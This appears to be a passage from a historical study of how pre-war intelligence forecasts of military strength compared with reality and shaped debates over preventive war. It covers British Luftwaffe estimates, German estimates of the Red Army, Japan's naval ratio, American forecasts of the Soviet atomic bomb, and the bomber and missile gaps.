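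Two British official histories on ibiblio make it possible to compare forecasts of the German air force, the Luftwaffe, with the real force. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* covers the Royal Air Force (RAF), and *The Eve of the War* covers home defence.

| Date | British belief or forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 1934 | Two estimates of all German military aircraft, the lower being 600 | 584 operational aircraft in December |
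| March 1935 | Cabinet: Germany has reached parity. Air Staff: the RAF is still considerably stronger | At most 1,000 German operational aircraft, against at least 3,000 British, including reserves |
| May 1935 | 1,500 German first-line aircraft by March 1937, ready for war two years later | No known German strength returns from December 1934 to August 1938 |
| October 1936 | A war in 1939 would open with an attempted "knock-out blow" from the air | No such attack in 1939 |
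| September 1938 | The same fear, now immediate | 2,999 aircraft besides transports, including 1,040 serviceable bombers |

In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who became prime minister the next year, told Parliament that Germany's air strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe. He forecast that Britain would still have a margin of nearly 50% a year later if neither country changed its programme. Germany adopted a larger programme in January 1935. Two months later Hitler told two visiting British ministers that his air force already equalled the RAF and would grow to match France's.

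Hitler was lying, or he was comparing Germany's total with Britain's first line (aircraft in regular combat units, excluding reserves and trainers). German factories were then making only about 200 aircraft of all kinds a month. The Air Staff, the RAF's professional leadership, rightly rejected the claim, but the Cabinet believed it. In May Baldwin told Parliament that he had been "completely wrong" about the future and that the only facts he had came from Hitler. His figures for 1934 had been sound, but the forecast failed because it assumed that Germany would keep to its existing plan.

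The ministers then proposed expanding the RAF by 1937, while the airmen proposed 1939 because they feared that rapid growth would ruin the quality of the service. They reasoned that Germany might have 1,500 first-line aircraft by 1937 but would need two more years to train crews and build up reserves. Winston Churchill, then out of office, repeatedly attacked the figure of 1,500 as too low. By September 1938 the Luftwaffe had twice that number, so the pause that the Air Staff expected never came. The airmen were partly right about training, since only 744 of the 1,171 German bomber crews available that month were fully trained.

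After 1936 the larger error was overestimating what bombers could do. According to Weapons and Warfare, the military planners who studied a war beginning in 1939 were convinced that Germany could concentrate its whole air force on Britain from the first day. They expected some 20,000 casualties in London within 24 hours and 150,000 within a week. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians in the eight months from September 1940 to May 1941, when the Luftwaffe was flying from captured bases in France and the Low Countries. In 1938 it would have had to fly from Germany. General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air fleet would have had the task, reported in September 1938 that he lacked the means for a decisive campaign against Britain.

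The accuracy of Churchill's forecast of German air strength depends on which aircraft one counts. His biographer Martin Gilbert credited him with correctly forecasting at least 4,300 first-line aircraft by September 1939. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, replies that the true figure was 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft, which would make the forecast almost 50% too high. HyperWar Foundation's *First-line Aircraft* gives a figure close to the forecast, 4,131 from Luftwaffe records, but that total includes 552 transports and aircraft that were not fit to fly.

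French estimates also tended to be alarmist. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the German border region that the peace treaties had demilitarised. The French general staff put German strength there at about 295,000 men by counting police, party militias and labour units as soldiers. The regular troops numbered a few tens of thousands, and only about 3,000 of them went west of the Rhine. In August 1938 the Luftwaffe put on a display for the head of the French air force, General Joseph Vuillemin, who came home warning that his force would not survive two weeks of war.

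### Why Britain and France waited

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders did not see the Rhineland crisis as the last easy chance to stop Hitler, though many writers have since called it that. In their account, ministers understood the Nazi threat and did not expect appeasement (making concessions to Germany) to prevent an eventual war. The ministers believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

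If so, the British forecast gave no reason for a preventive war, because British leaders expected their odds to improve. They had to forecast Britain's growth as well as Germany's, and delay made sense to them even if they thought war was certain.

They were largely right about the air defence of Britain. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Britain and France let Germany annex the Czechoslovak borderlands, Fighter Command had 29 squadrons ready to mobilise. Only five had modern fighters, whose guns did not work above 15,000 feet. The radar chain covered part of the east coast. London had 142 of its planned 450 barrage balloons, and about a third of the planned anti-aircraft guns were available. British factories made 158 aircraft in April 1938 and almost 800 a month by the outbreak of war, matching German output. By then the RAF also had a reserve of about 200 modern fighters.

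In numbers, though, Britain fell further behind before it gained ground. By the HyperWar Foundation's figures, which exclude German transports, the RAF's first-line strength was 66% of the Luftwaffe's in September 1938, 53% a year later and 70% in August 1940. The comparison is rough because the British figures are official establishments, while the German ones are aircraft actually held, and the 1940 figure includes Dominion and Allied aircraft under RAF control. The ratio fell in 1939 partly because the RAF decided to withdraw obsolescent aircraft.

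The delay greatly weakened the Allies on land. The Munich agreement deprived France of about thirty Czech divisions, and in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks. Just before the war the British and French air forces together had about 3,400 first-line aircraft at home, close to the German total, but according to the official history of home defence at ibiblio, the Luftwaffe was in effect substantially stronger than both combined.

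Critics doubt that the estimates led to appeasement. Wark regards faulty intelligence as crucial in shaping the policy, but one reviewer of his book concluded that Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, used intelligence to support views he already held. British rearmament gives this objection some support. In 1935 the Cabinet accepted Hitler's word over its own Air Staff's estimate. In 1937 it rejected a new expansion plan because of the cost, then approved it within days of the German march into Austria in March 1938. Ministers had learned something about Hitler's intentions from the annexation, but very little about how many aircraft he had.

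If the British government was mainly buying time, we might also expect it to have used the time better. Until the spring of 1938 ministers would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade. After Munich, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that the burden of armaments might break the country's back, and that this was one reason he had tried to remove the causes of the arms race. Ripsman and Levy's argument still holds in part, because the Treasury thought that Britain could win only a long war and would need a sound economy to fight one. In *Correspondence*, Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the debate over how to interpret these decisions.

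Scott Silverstone argues that British ministers held back in 1936 because they feared an attack would leave the German problem unsolved and produce an unstable settlement that few people regarded as legitimate. They had the example of the Ruhr in 1923, when French and Belgian troops seized Germany's main industrial region and gained little. On this view, even a perfect forecast of the Luftwaffe's growth would not have led Britain to attack in 1936. Fear of bombing probably mattered more in 1938, when ministers thought they might be at war within days and knew how weak their defences were.

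### What German intelligence expected in the Soviet Union

Hitler and the commander of the German army first discussed invading the Soviet Union in July 1940. They assumed that it had 50 to 75 good divisions in Europe and that Germany would need 80 to 100. By the invasion on 22 June 1941, the German estimate of the whole Red Army had risen to about 200 divisions.

At first the campaign seemed to justify German confidence. On 3 July Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won in two weeks. On 11 August, in an entry quoted in Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*, he admitted that "we have underestimated the Russian colossus". The army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Halder noted that the new divisions were poorly armed and often poorly led, but that whenever the Germans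 destroyed a dozen, the Russians put up another dozen.

His figures combine two mistakes. The Germans undercounted existing Soviet forces by about a third, since the Red Army already had about 300 divisions on the day of the invasion, many of them well below full strength. They also failed to foresee how fast the Soviet Union could raise new units. Weapons and Warfare reports that it had called up 5.3 million reservists by the end of June, and that it moved 97 existing divisions west over the summer and created at least 194 new ones.

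The Germans also underestimated the number of Soviet tanks. General Heinz Guderian, who commanded a tank group in the invasion, had put the number at 10,000 in a 1937 book, and later wrote that the reports he had used suggested 17,000. He recalled that on 4 August 1941 Hitler told him he might never have started the war if he had believed the book's figure. The Red Army had more than 20,000 tanks in June 1941, although a large share needed repair.

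Soviet factories built about 6,600 tanks in 1941, most of them after the invasion, and more than 24,000 in 1942, even though the government had moved much of the industry to the Urals and beyond. Halder claimed after the war that Hitler flew into a rage in 1942 at an estimate of at least 1,200 new Soviet tanks a month. The true average that year was about 2,000.

German intelligence had little information about the Soviet armed forces because Soviet security was tight and foreigners could hardly travel. A German description quoted in Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* named only the probable head of the Soviet armed forces and listed the details of his general staff as unknown. Officers relied instead on what they had seen of the Red Army, above all its dismal performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and on their knowledge that Stalin had imprisoned or shot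 many of its senior commanders. The Soviet Union had enough men and factories to make up for enormous early losses, which the war against Finland was too small to reveal.

### Whether the attack on the Soviet Union was preventive

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that Germany's war against the Soviet Union in 1941, like its war in 1914, was preventive. In Copeland's view, German leaders feared that the Soviet Union, with its larger population and territory and its rapid industrialisation, would eventually dominate Germany, and they wanted to fight while they still had the advantage. Hitler sometimes reasoned this way. At a conference on 9 January 1941 he called the Red Army a colossus of clay without a head, but added that no one could foresee how it would develop. Since Russia had to be beaten in any case, he said, it was better to do it now, while its army was badly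 led and badly equipped.

The words "in any case" are the best evidence for Copeland's critics. Hitler had called for the conquest of land in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, long before the Soviet Union was a leading military power, and he planned the war of 1941 as one of extermination and settlement. So he would have had a motive to attack even a stagnant Soviet Union. He also had the more immediate aim of making Britain give up. In July 1940 he told his generals that Britain was holding out in the hope of Soviet and American help, and would lose heart once Russia was beaten.

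*Icebreaker*, by the Soviet defector Viktor Suvorov, popularised a different claim, that Hitler struck just before Stalin could, which would make the attack pre-emptive. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky rejects this in *Grand Delusion* (1999), which shows Stalin trying to avoid war in 1941 and dismissing repeated warnings of the invasion. Soviet generals did draft a plan for a first strike that May, but there is no good evidence that Stalin approved it. German planners had not been expecting a Soviet attack. In August 1940 General Erich Marcks, who drafted an early invasion plan, had regretted that the Russians would not do Germany the favour of attacking.

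Fear of Soviet growth therefore helped Hitler justify attacking in 1941 instead of later, but it was not his main motive, so the invasion does not count as a preventive war. The forecast of Soviet growth was sound. The Red Army had more than doubled in size since 1938 and was beginning to receive the T-34, a better tank than any Germany had. Hitler's fatal mistake was to overestimate his chances of victory in 1941, which led him to think he had little to lose by attacking at once.

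### Japan's forecast of the naval balance

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and depended on the United States for about four-fifths of its oil. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, which soon ended American oil sales to Japan. The Japanese navy had fuel for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight.

Japanese naval officers had believed since about 1907 that they needed a fleet at least 70% as large as the American one to defend the western Pacific. Arms-control treaties held Japan to 60% in battleships until it left the system at the end of 1936. Heavy spending then brought the Japanese fleet up to about 70% of American strength. But in July 1940 the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which enlarged the planned American fleet by about 70%. Japan could not match this expansion, and its naval planners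 forecast that the ratio would fall steeply.

| | Late 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast Japanese strength as a share of American | 70% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Square of that share | 49% | 42% | 25% | 9% |

The second row matters because of a rule that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose that every ship in a battle can fire at every enemy ship, and that all the ships are equally good. Each fleet then loses ships at a rate proportional to the size of the other fleet. If *J* and *U* are the numbers of Japanese and American ships and *k* is the rate at which one ship destroys others, then

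d*J*/d*t* = −*kU* and d*U*/d*t* = −*kJ*.

The difference *U*² − *J*² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If 70 Japanese ships fight 100 American ones to the finish, the Americans win with about 71 ships left, the square root of 100² − 70². Against only 30 Japanese ships, they win with about 95 left.

Japan would therefore lose a straight fight even with a fleet 70% the size of the American one. Its planners meant to use submarines, aircraft and night attacks to wear the American fleet down as it crossed the Pacific, and then to fight the main battle on equal terms. At 70% they had to sink 30 of every 100 American ships before that battle, which they thought possible, but at 30% they would have had to sink 70. In 1941 the American fleet was divided between two oceans, so the ratio in the Pacific was better for Japan than the overall ratio.

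Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval general staff, told a conference of Japan's leaders on 21 July 1941 that Japan now had a chance of defeating the United States, but that this chance would shrink with time. He said Japan would find it hard to cope by the second half of 1942. The oil embargo then shortened the timetable, because the navy was using up its reserves while it waited.

The evidence behind the forecast was unusually good, because Congress had debated the American programme in public and warships take years to build. Between the attack on Pearl Harbor and the end of 1944, the US Navy commissioned eight battleships, fourteen large Essex-class aircraft carriers and nine light carriers. It had ordered eleven of the Essex-class ships by September 1940, so most of that growth was already under way before Japan attacked.

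By the end of 1944 the United States had 23 battleships and 25 fleet and light carriers, while Japan had five of each. Those ratios of about 20% are below the forecast 30%, but they reflect losses as well as construction. Counting every ship that served between Pearl Harbor and the end of 1944, Japan had 12 battleships to America's 25, and 20 fleet and light carriers to America's 30. The forecast was therefore too pessimistic for the largest ships, although Japan reached its carrier total partly by converting liners and other vessels.

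Japan's relative strength fell more steeply in other categories. The United States also built dozens of small escort carriers and hundreds of destroyers and escorts, and in 1944 it produced about 96,000 aircraft to Japan's 28,000. These figures are an imperfect test of the Japanese navy's forecast, because the war itself shaped what both countries built, but they do confirm that Japan was losing ground quickly, as the navy had said.

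### What Japan expected from war

Even if a rival's rise means that a war would go worse later, a war now may still go badly, and Japan's leaders had much weaker grounds for expecting success than for expecting decline. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In the autumn of 1941 Nagano promised good prospects only for the first two years.

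In the bargaining model, if the declining state in the earlier example had a 20% chance of winning today instead of 60%, the decline needed to justify war would rise from 15 percentage points to 25. The state has only 20 points to lose, so no forecast of decline, however bleak or accurate, could justify war.

On 15 November 1941, Japan's leaders adopted a policy paper setting out how they hoped to end the war without conquering the United States. Japan would seize South-East Asia and its oil, and hold a defensive perimeter in the Pacific. Germany and Italy would defeat Britain, and the Americans, left on their own, would lose the will to continue. Japan controlled only the first of these steps. Its attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December then united American opinion behind the war.

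The plan also relied on Germany's judgement of the Soviet Union. Japanese leaders expected Germany to win or at least dominate Europe, which looked likely in the summer of 1941. On 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor, the Red Army began a counter-offensive outside Moscow with some of the forces that German intelligence had not foreseen.

The Japanese government had better advice from its own Total War Research Institute. In August 1941 the institute had about thirty-five young officials, officers and businessmen act as a cabinet and play out a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would win early battles but run short of ships and materials in a long war and lose, with the Soviet Union joining its enemies near the end. General Tojo Hideki, then war minister, heard the results and replied that real wars did not follow such exercises, citing Japan's unexpected victory over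 Russia in 1905.

Tojo and his colleagues knew that the war was a gamble, but they thought the alternative was certain ruin. The United States would not restore normal trade until Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. These terms were much worse for Japan than those a rising state is assumed to offer in the model, so the Japanese were not turning down a generous settlement. On 5 November Tojo, by then prime minister, told a conference before the emperor that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Withdrawal would have meant giving up Japan's gains in China and humiliating its army, but by going to war Japan lost its whole empire and about three million lives, and came under foreign occupation.

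## American forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb and the preventive war debate, 1945–1954

From August 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. The United States was therefore a declining state, even though it was the strongest in the world. American officials overestimated how much time they had, whereas German leaders in 1914 had feared that they were running out of time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

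### The forecasts

The longest forecast came from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. In 1945 he thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and he knew that the United States and Britain were buying up the best uranium ore elsewhere. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had already told the secretary of war in September 1944 that any country with good scientists and engineers could reach the position the United States was then in within three or four years.

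From 1946, the office that became the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates produced the forecasts. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) covers them up to the Soviet test.

| Date of forecast | When the first Soviet bomb was expected |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
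| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |

Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. In December 1947 the analysts said they could not estimate a probable date for a Soviet bomb. Seven months later they gave one in a memorandum to President Harry Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, although they still could not determine how far the project had progressed.

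The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 but had not expected it so soon. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, describes how an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September picked up radioactive debris on its filters. On 20 September the CIA's estimators, apparently out of touch with the scientists analysing the debris, issued another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

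The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency's forecast of the Soviet bomb had been wrong by only a few months. The earliest date the agency had thought possible was off by roughly that much, but the date it had thought most probable was nearly four years too late.

### What the analysts saw and missed

Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war, and the secret police ran the weapons plants. American analysts therefore tried to infer Soviet progress from what they could measure or trace, such as ore, factories and people. They learned much about the German scientists working for the Soviet Union. The physicist Adolf Krebs returned from a job interview near Moscow and reported that a German team there was already producing uranium by a new process.

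The best clue came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source reported that the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Chemists can use pure calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping documents later showed that the calcium went to the German team's plant. The analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

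The analysts did not believe that the Soviet Union had enough ore to sustain the large reactors that the calcium implied. In June 1947 they put Soviet supplies at 514 tons of uranium oxide, with another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They therefore concluded that the programme was going badly. Their ore figures came from pre-war geological surveys, but by 1946 Soviet miners were working poorer deposits in the Urals, of which Western intelligence had no direct evidence.

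Even the ore the analysts knew about was probably enough for a first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, and the first Soviet reactor built to make plutonium held roughly 150 tons. An ore shortage would have done more to limit the number of Soviet bombs than to delay the first.

Steury also faults the analysts for using American experience as a timetable, but that timetable was close to the actual Soviet pace. The United States had taken 31 months to get from its first experimental reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the reactor stage, and adding 31 months gave them January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had in fact started up six months earlier, in December 1946, and the first bomb test followed 32 months later. The analysts' larger mistake was to treat January 1950 as the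 worst case and then to move the probable date to 1953.

By July 1949 American estimators had evidence that the Soviet Union had finished what looked like a plant for extracting plutonium. They suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract.

They also missed the contribution of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the Manhattan Project, had given Soviet intelligence detailed information about the American plutonium bomb. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Yet in July 1950, months after Fuchs confessed, the CIA still held that Soviet spies in the American project had not helped their country.

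The forecasts also left out the priority that Stalin gave the bomb project, which the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) acknowledged only after the test. The CIA's estimators gave the subject much less priority. Steury found none devoted to the Soviet bomb among the roughly eighty estimates they wrote between 1946 and 1949.

### Who wanted to strike first

In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic America would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before they became a threat. But he forecast that Soviet plants would not become a threat for many years.

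Some of the best-known supporters of a showdown were British. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that the philosopher publicly supported a form of preventive war soon after 1945. Russell wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into a world government, and to threaten war if it refused. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, also favoured forcing a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

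In Washington, the idea of preventive war circulated mainly in secret papers and lectures. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a board of officers and scientists that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The board concluded in December 1947 that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked the passage for Truman's attention and did not try to discredit it. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to the board, went further in 1948 and recommended a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons.

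Some of this thinking was closer to pre-emption, though Gentile counts it all as preventive. The Bikini board wanted the power to strike an enemy that was preparing a surprise attack, and the defence secretary, James Forrestal, described the proposal as a way to frustrate an atomic attack. In Ofstie's war, the United States would not have waited for such preparations. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, blurred the difference by arguing that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to eventually destroy America.

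The most open calls for war came after the Soviet test, in the first months of the Korean War. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing even to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Days later Anderson told a reporter that, if ordered to, he could destroy Russia's five atomic sites within a week. The air force removed him from his post, and Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

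Historians disagree about how much support preventive war had. The strategist Bernard Brodie recalled in 1959 that it had been a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) found such thinking surprisingly widespread in the government and the armed forces until late 1954. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) likewise treats it as a question that persisted after the American atomic monopoly ended. Brodie's and Trachtenberg's views are partly compatible, since many officials worried about the shifting balance without recommending an attack.

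### The danger date in NSC 68

After the test, American officials had to forecast how quickly a single bomb would become an arsenal. The best-known answer is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy that a team under Paul Nitze of the State Department completed in April 1950. It used CIA estimates of the Soviet stockpile:

| Date | Forecast Soviet bombs |
|---|---|
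| Mid-1950 | 10–20 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 |

For Nitze's team, the critical date was when the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs. They had no evaluated estimate of Soviet bombing accuracy, so they assumed for planning that 40–60% of the bombs would reach their targets. At the midpoint, 100 of the 200 bombs would reach American targets, enough to damage the country seriously. The year of greatest danger thus depended on a forecast of Soviet bomb production and a guess about accuracy.

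The production forecast was too high, though not wildly so by 1954. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American research and campaign group, later estimated that the Soviet Union had about five bombs in 1950 and 150 in 1954. Delivery was the greater weakness. Nitze's team believed that the Soviet Union already had more than enough bombers for its bombs, but its main bomber could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight. American estimators had first underrated Soviet progress and then overrated it, and they would overrate Soviet bombers and missiles again later in the decade.

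Nitze's team considered preventive war as one of four options and rejected it. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already waging war by other means, and that only a war would make free countries mobilise their resources. The team called the second argument powerful, but expected that the Soviet government would keep fighting after an atomic attack and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that a stable peace would be hard to build afterwards. They did allow for a pre-emptive attack.

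NSC 68 recommended rearmament, which would delay the critical date. In the bargaining model, this reduces the size of the power shift. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after which American military spending more than tripled. The forecast for 1954 had assumed that existing American programmes would continue, so it is impossible to know whether that year would have been as dangerous as predicted without the build-up.

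### Eisenhower's decision

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, soon rejected planning for a single year of danger and wanted a defence that the country could afford indefinitely. That summer he set up Project Solarium, in which three teams argued for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. None of the three strategies was preventive war, but the idea still had supporters. Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, drawing on the historian Richard Rhodes, reports that a committee under the retired general James Doolittle proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms and attacking if it did not.

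In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. On 8 September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Americans might then have to ask whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war". Trachtenberg takes this as evidence that the president was seriously considering the question. But the passage is conditional, and Eisenhower often argued a case on paper before deciding against it. Unlike most advocates of preventive war, he worried about the expense of a permanent arms race as well as the risk of losing a later war.

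In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would violate the principles on which the country was founded. Eisenhower raised a more practical objection when he spoke to senior officers that June. He said victory would leave a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked what anyone would do with it. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and late in the year he approved a policy paper that formally ruled it out.

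### What the underestimate changed

The forecasts probably removed some urgency. Groves could favour destroying a rival's atomic plants without calling for immediate action. Military spending stayed low throughout the American atomic monopoly, and the network that detected the Soviet test began routine operation only months before it. On 31 January 1950, after the test had shown the forecasts to be wrong, Truman ordered both work on the hydrogen bomb and the strategic review that became NSC 68.

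Truman's response to the Soviet atomic test suggests that the belief that there was plenty of time was not the main thing preventing a war. If it had been, the test should have made war much more likely. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only a few. Advocates of preventive war became louder after the test, but Truman chose to rearm. His choice is imperfect evidence of what he would have done in 1947 with an accurate forecast, because by 1950 even a few Soviet bombs might have destroyed London or Paris.

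American leaders also had good reason to doubt that they could win quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* notes that planners assumed they would have many atomic bombs when the stockpile was nine. It was only about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities and concluded that it would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight. An accurate forecast of the Soviet bomb would have given Truman a reason to attack soon, when he had few bombs to use.

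Even a successful war would have done enormous harm, above all to America's allies. War planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe regardless of the damage to Soviet cities. Nitze's team feared that a long war would destroy free institutions there and cripple the region's ability to recover.

The importance of moral objections is harder to establish. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Defense Department's files, calls American aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason for restraint. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, and Nitze's team relied on moral arguments even in a secret paper, where they had less need to impress the public. Yet the same government planned atomic attacks on cities if war came. Gentile also warns that Truman's later account makes the military thinking of the 1940s look more like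 deterrence than it was. The objection to striking first seems to have been genuine, but no president had to weigh it against the prospect of a quick, easy victory.

Judgements of Soviet intentions also weakened the case for preventive war. The CIA's most consistent message in these years was that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. A president who accepted that message had less reason to fear a Soviet bomb, whenever it came. A better forecast would more likely have led Truman to begin the 1950 build-up a few years early than to go to war.

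## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

American officials had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. In the later 1950s they made the opposite mistake, forecasting that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers, and then hundreds of long-range missiles, when it was building far fewer of either. Americans called the expected Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. Their worst fear was a surprise attack on the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), whose bombers carried most American nuclear weapons.

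### Bombers over Moscow

On 13 July 1955 American air attachés counted 28 new heavy jet bombers, which they called Bisons, at the annual Soviet air display in Moscow. According to a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, air force intelligence officers assumed that only about half of the existing Bisons had flown and concluded that the factory must be working much faster than they had thought. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the air force predicted 600–800 Bisons.

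The attachés may have counted some aircraft twice. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that the Soviet air force had flown the same bombers around in a wide loop. Kaplan mentions this only as a later, unconfirmed theory.

The air display was only one input to the bomber estimates. One plant, at Fili in Moscow, built all the Bisons. Air force analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts of workers, and applied a learning curve, the rule that factories need less labour per aircraft as they gain practice. Typically, each doubling of total output cuts that labour by a fifth, so the hundredth aircraft takes about 23% as much as the first. The analysts also expected a second plant to open once Fili reached peak output.

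These figures showed how many bombers Soviet factories might be able to build, but not how many the government had ordered. To estimate that number, the analysts relied on American targeting studies, which suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its presumed targets. The production forecast matched this supposed requirement, so each seemed to confirm the other.

The CIA had no authority at the time to analyse Soviet forces, but a team of its economists under Edward Proctor could study Soviet military spending, which required production figures. In the attachés' photographs of Bisons near the Fili plant, the team found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, while the air force had assumed ten. The aircraft also carried dates of manufacture,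 which left no time for the plant to have built the missing ones. Output was therefore about half the official estimate.

The air force objected that the sample was too small. But if each batch had contained ten aircraft, half of all Bisons would have carried the missing numbers, and the chance of photographing ten aircraft at random without finding any of those numbers would have been about one in a thousand.

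The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and provided a second check on the estimate. Its early photographs of nine bomber bases showed no Bisons. President Eisenhower could not publish this evidence without admitting to the flights, and that year Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than he had requested. Kaplan mainly credits the tail numbers with correcting the estimate, but even with that evidence, the CIA and the air force were deadlocked in 1957.

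By mid-1960 American estimators put the Soviet heavy bomber force at 135, about a quarter of the 1956 forecast. The State Department's edition of *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) gives 170–200, including tankers. Both figures are also estimates, but they rest on much better evidence than the forecast did.

### The missile forecasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Kaplan argues that Sputnik let American estimators drop the bomber forecast but keep the belief behind it, that the Soviet Union wanted a huge force for attacking the United States. They could simply conclude that it had chosen missiles instead. He points out that the forecast figure also stayed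 at 500.

In December, the intelligence agencies' forecast in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) put the first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The agencies had previously expected them in 1960–61, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They based the change on four launches from the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff dissented. He thought the first two launches had mainly tested satellite rockets and that the ICBM's own flight tests had not begun.

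In August 1958 the estimators moved their forecast date for the first ten Soviet missiles to 1959. They still judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles ready by 1961 or 1962, according to *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (State Department edition). In February 1960 they forecast a probable force for the first time, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (State Department edition). They now counted launchers, because a missile without a launch site is no immediate threat.

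By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree, and the State Department's edition of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* sets out three competing forecasts of the Soviet programme, each backed by different agencies. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) explain what each forecast implied for mid-1961. A joint estimate in June 1961 lowered the forecast, and the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that the agencies cut it sharply again in September.

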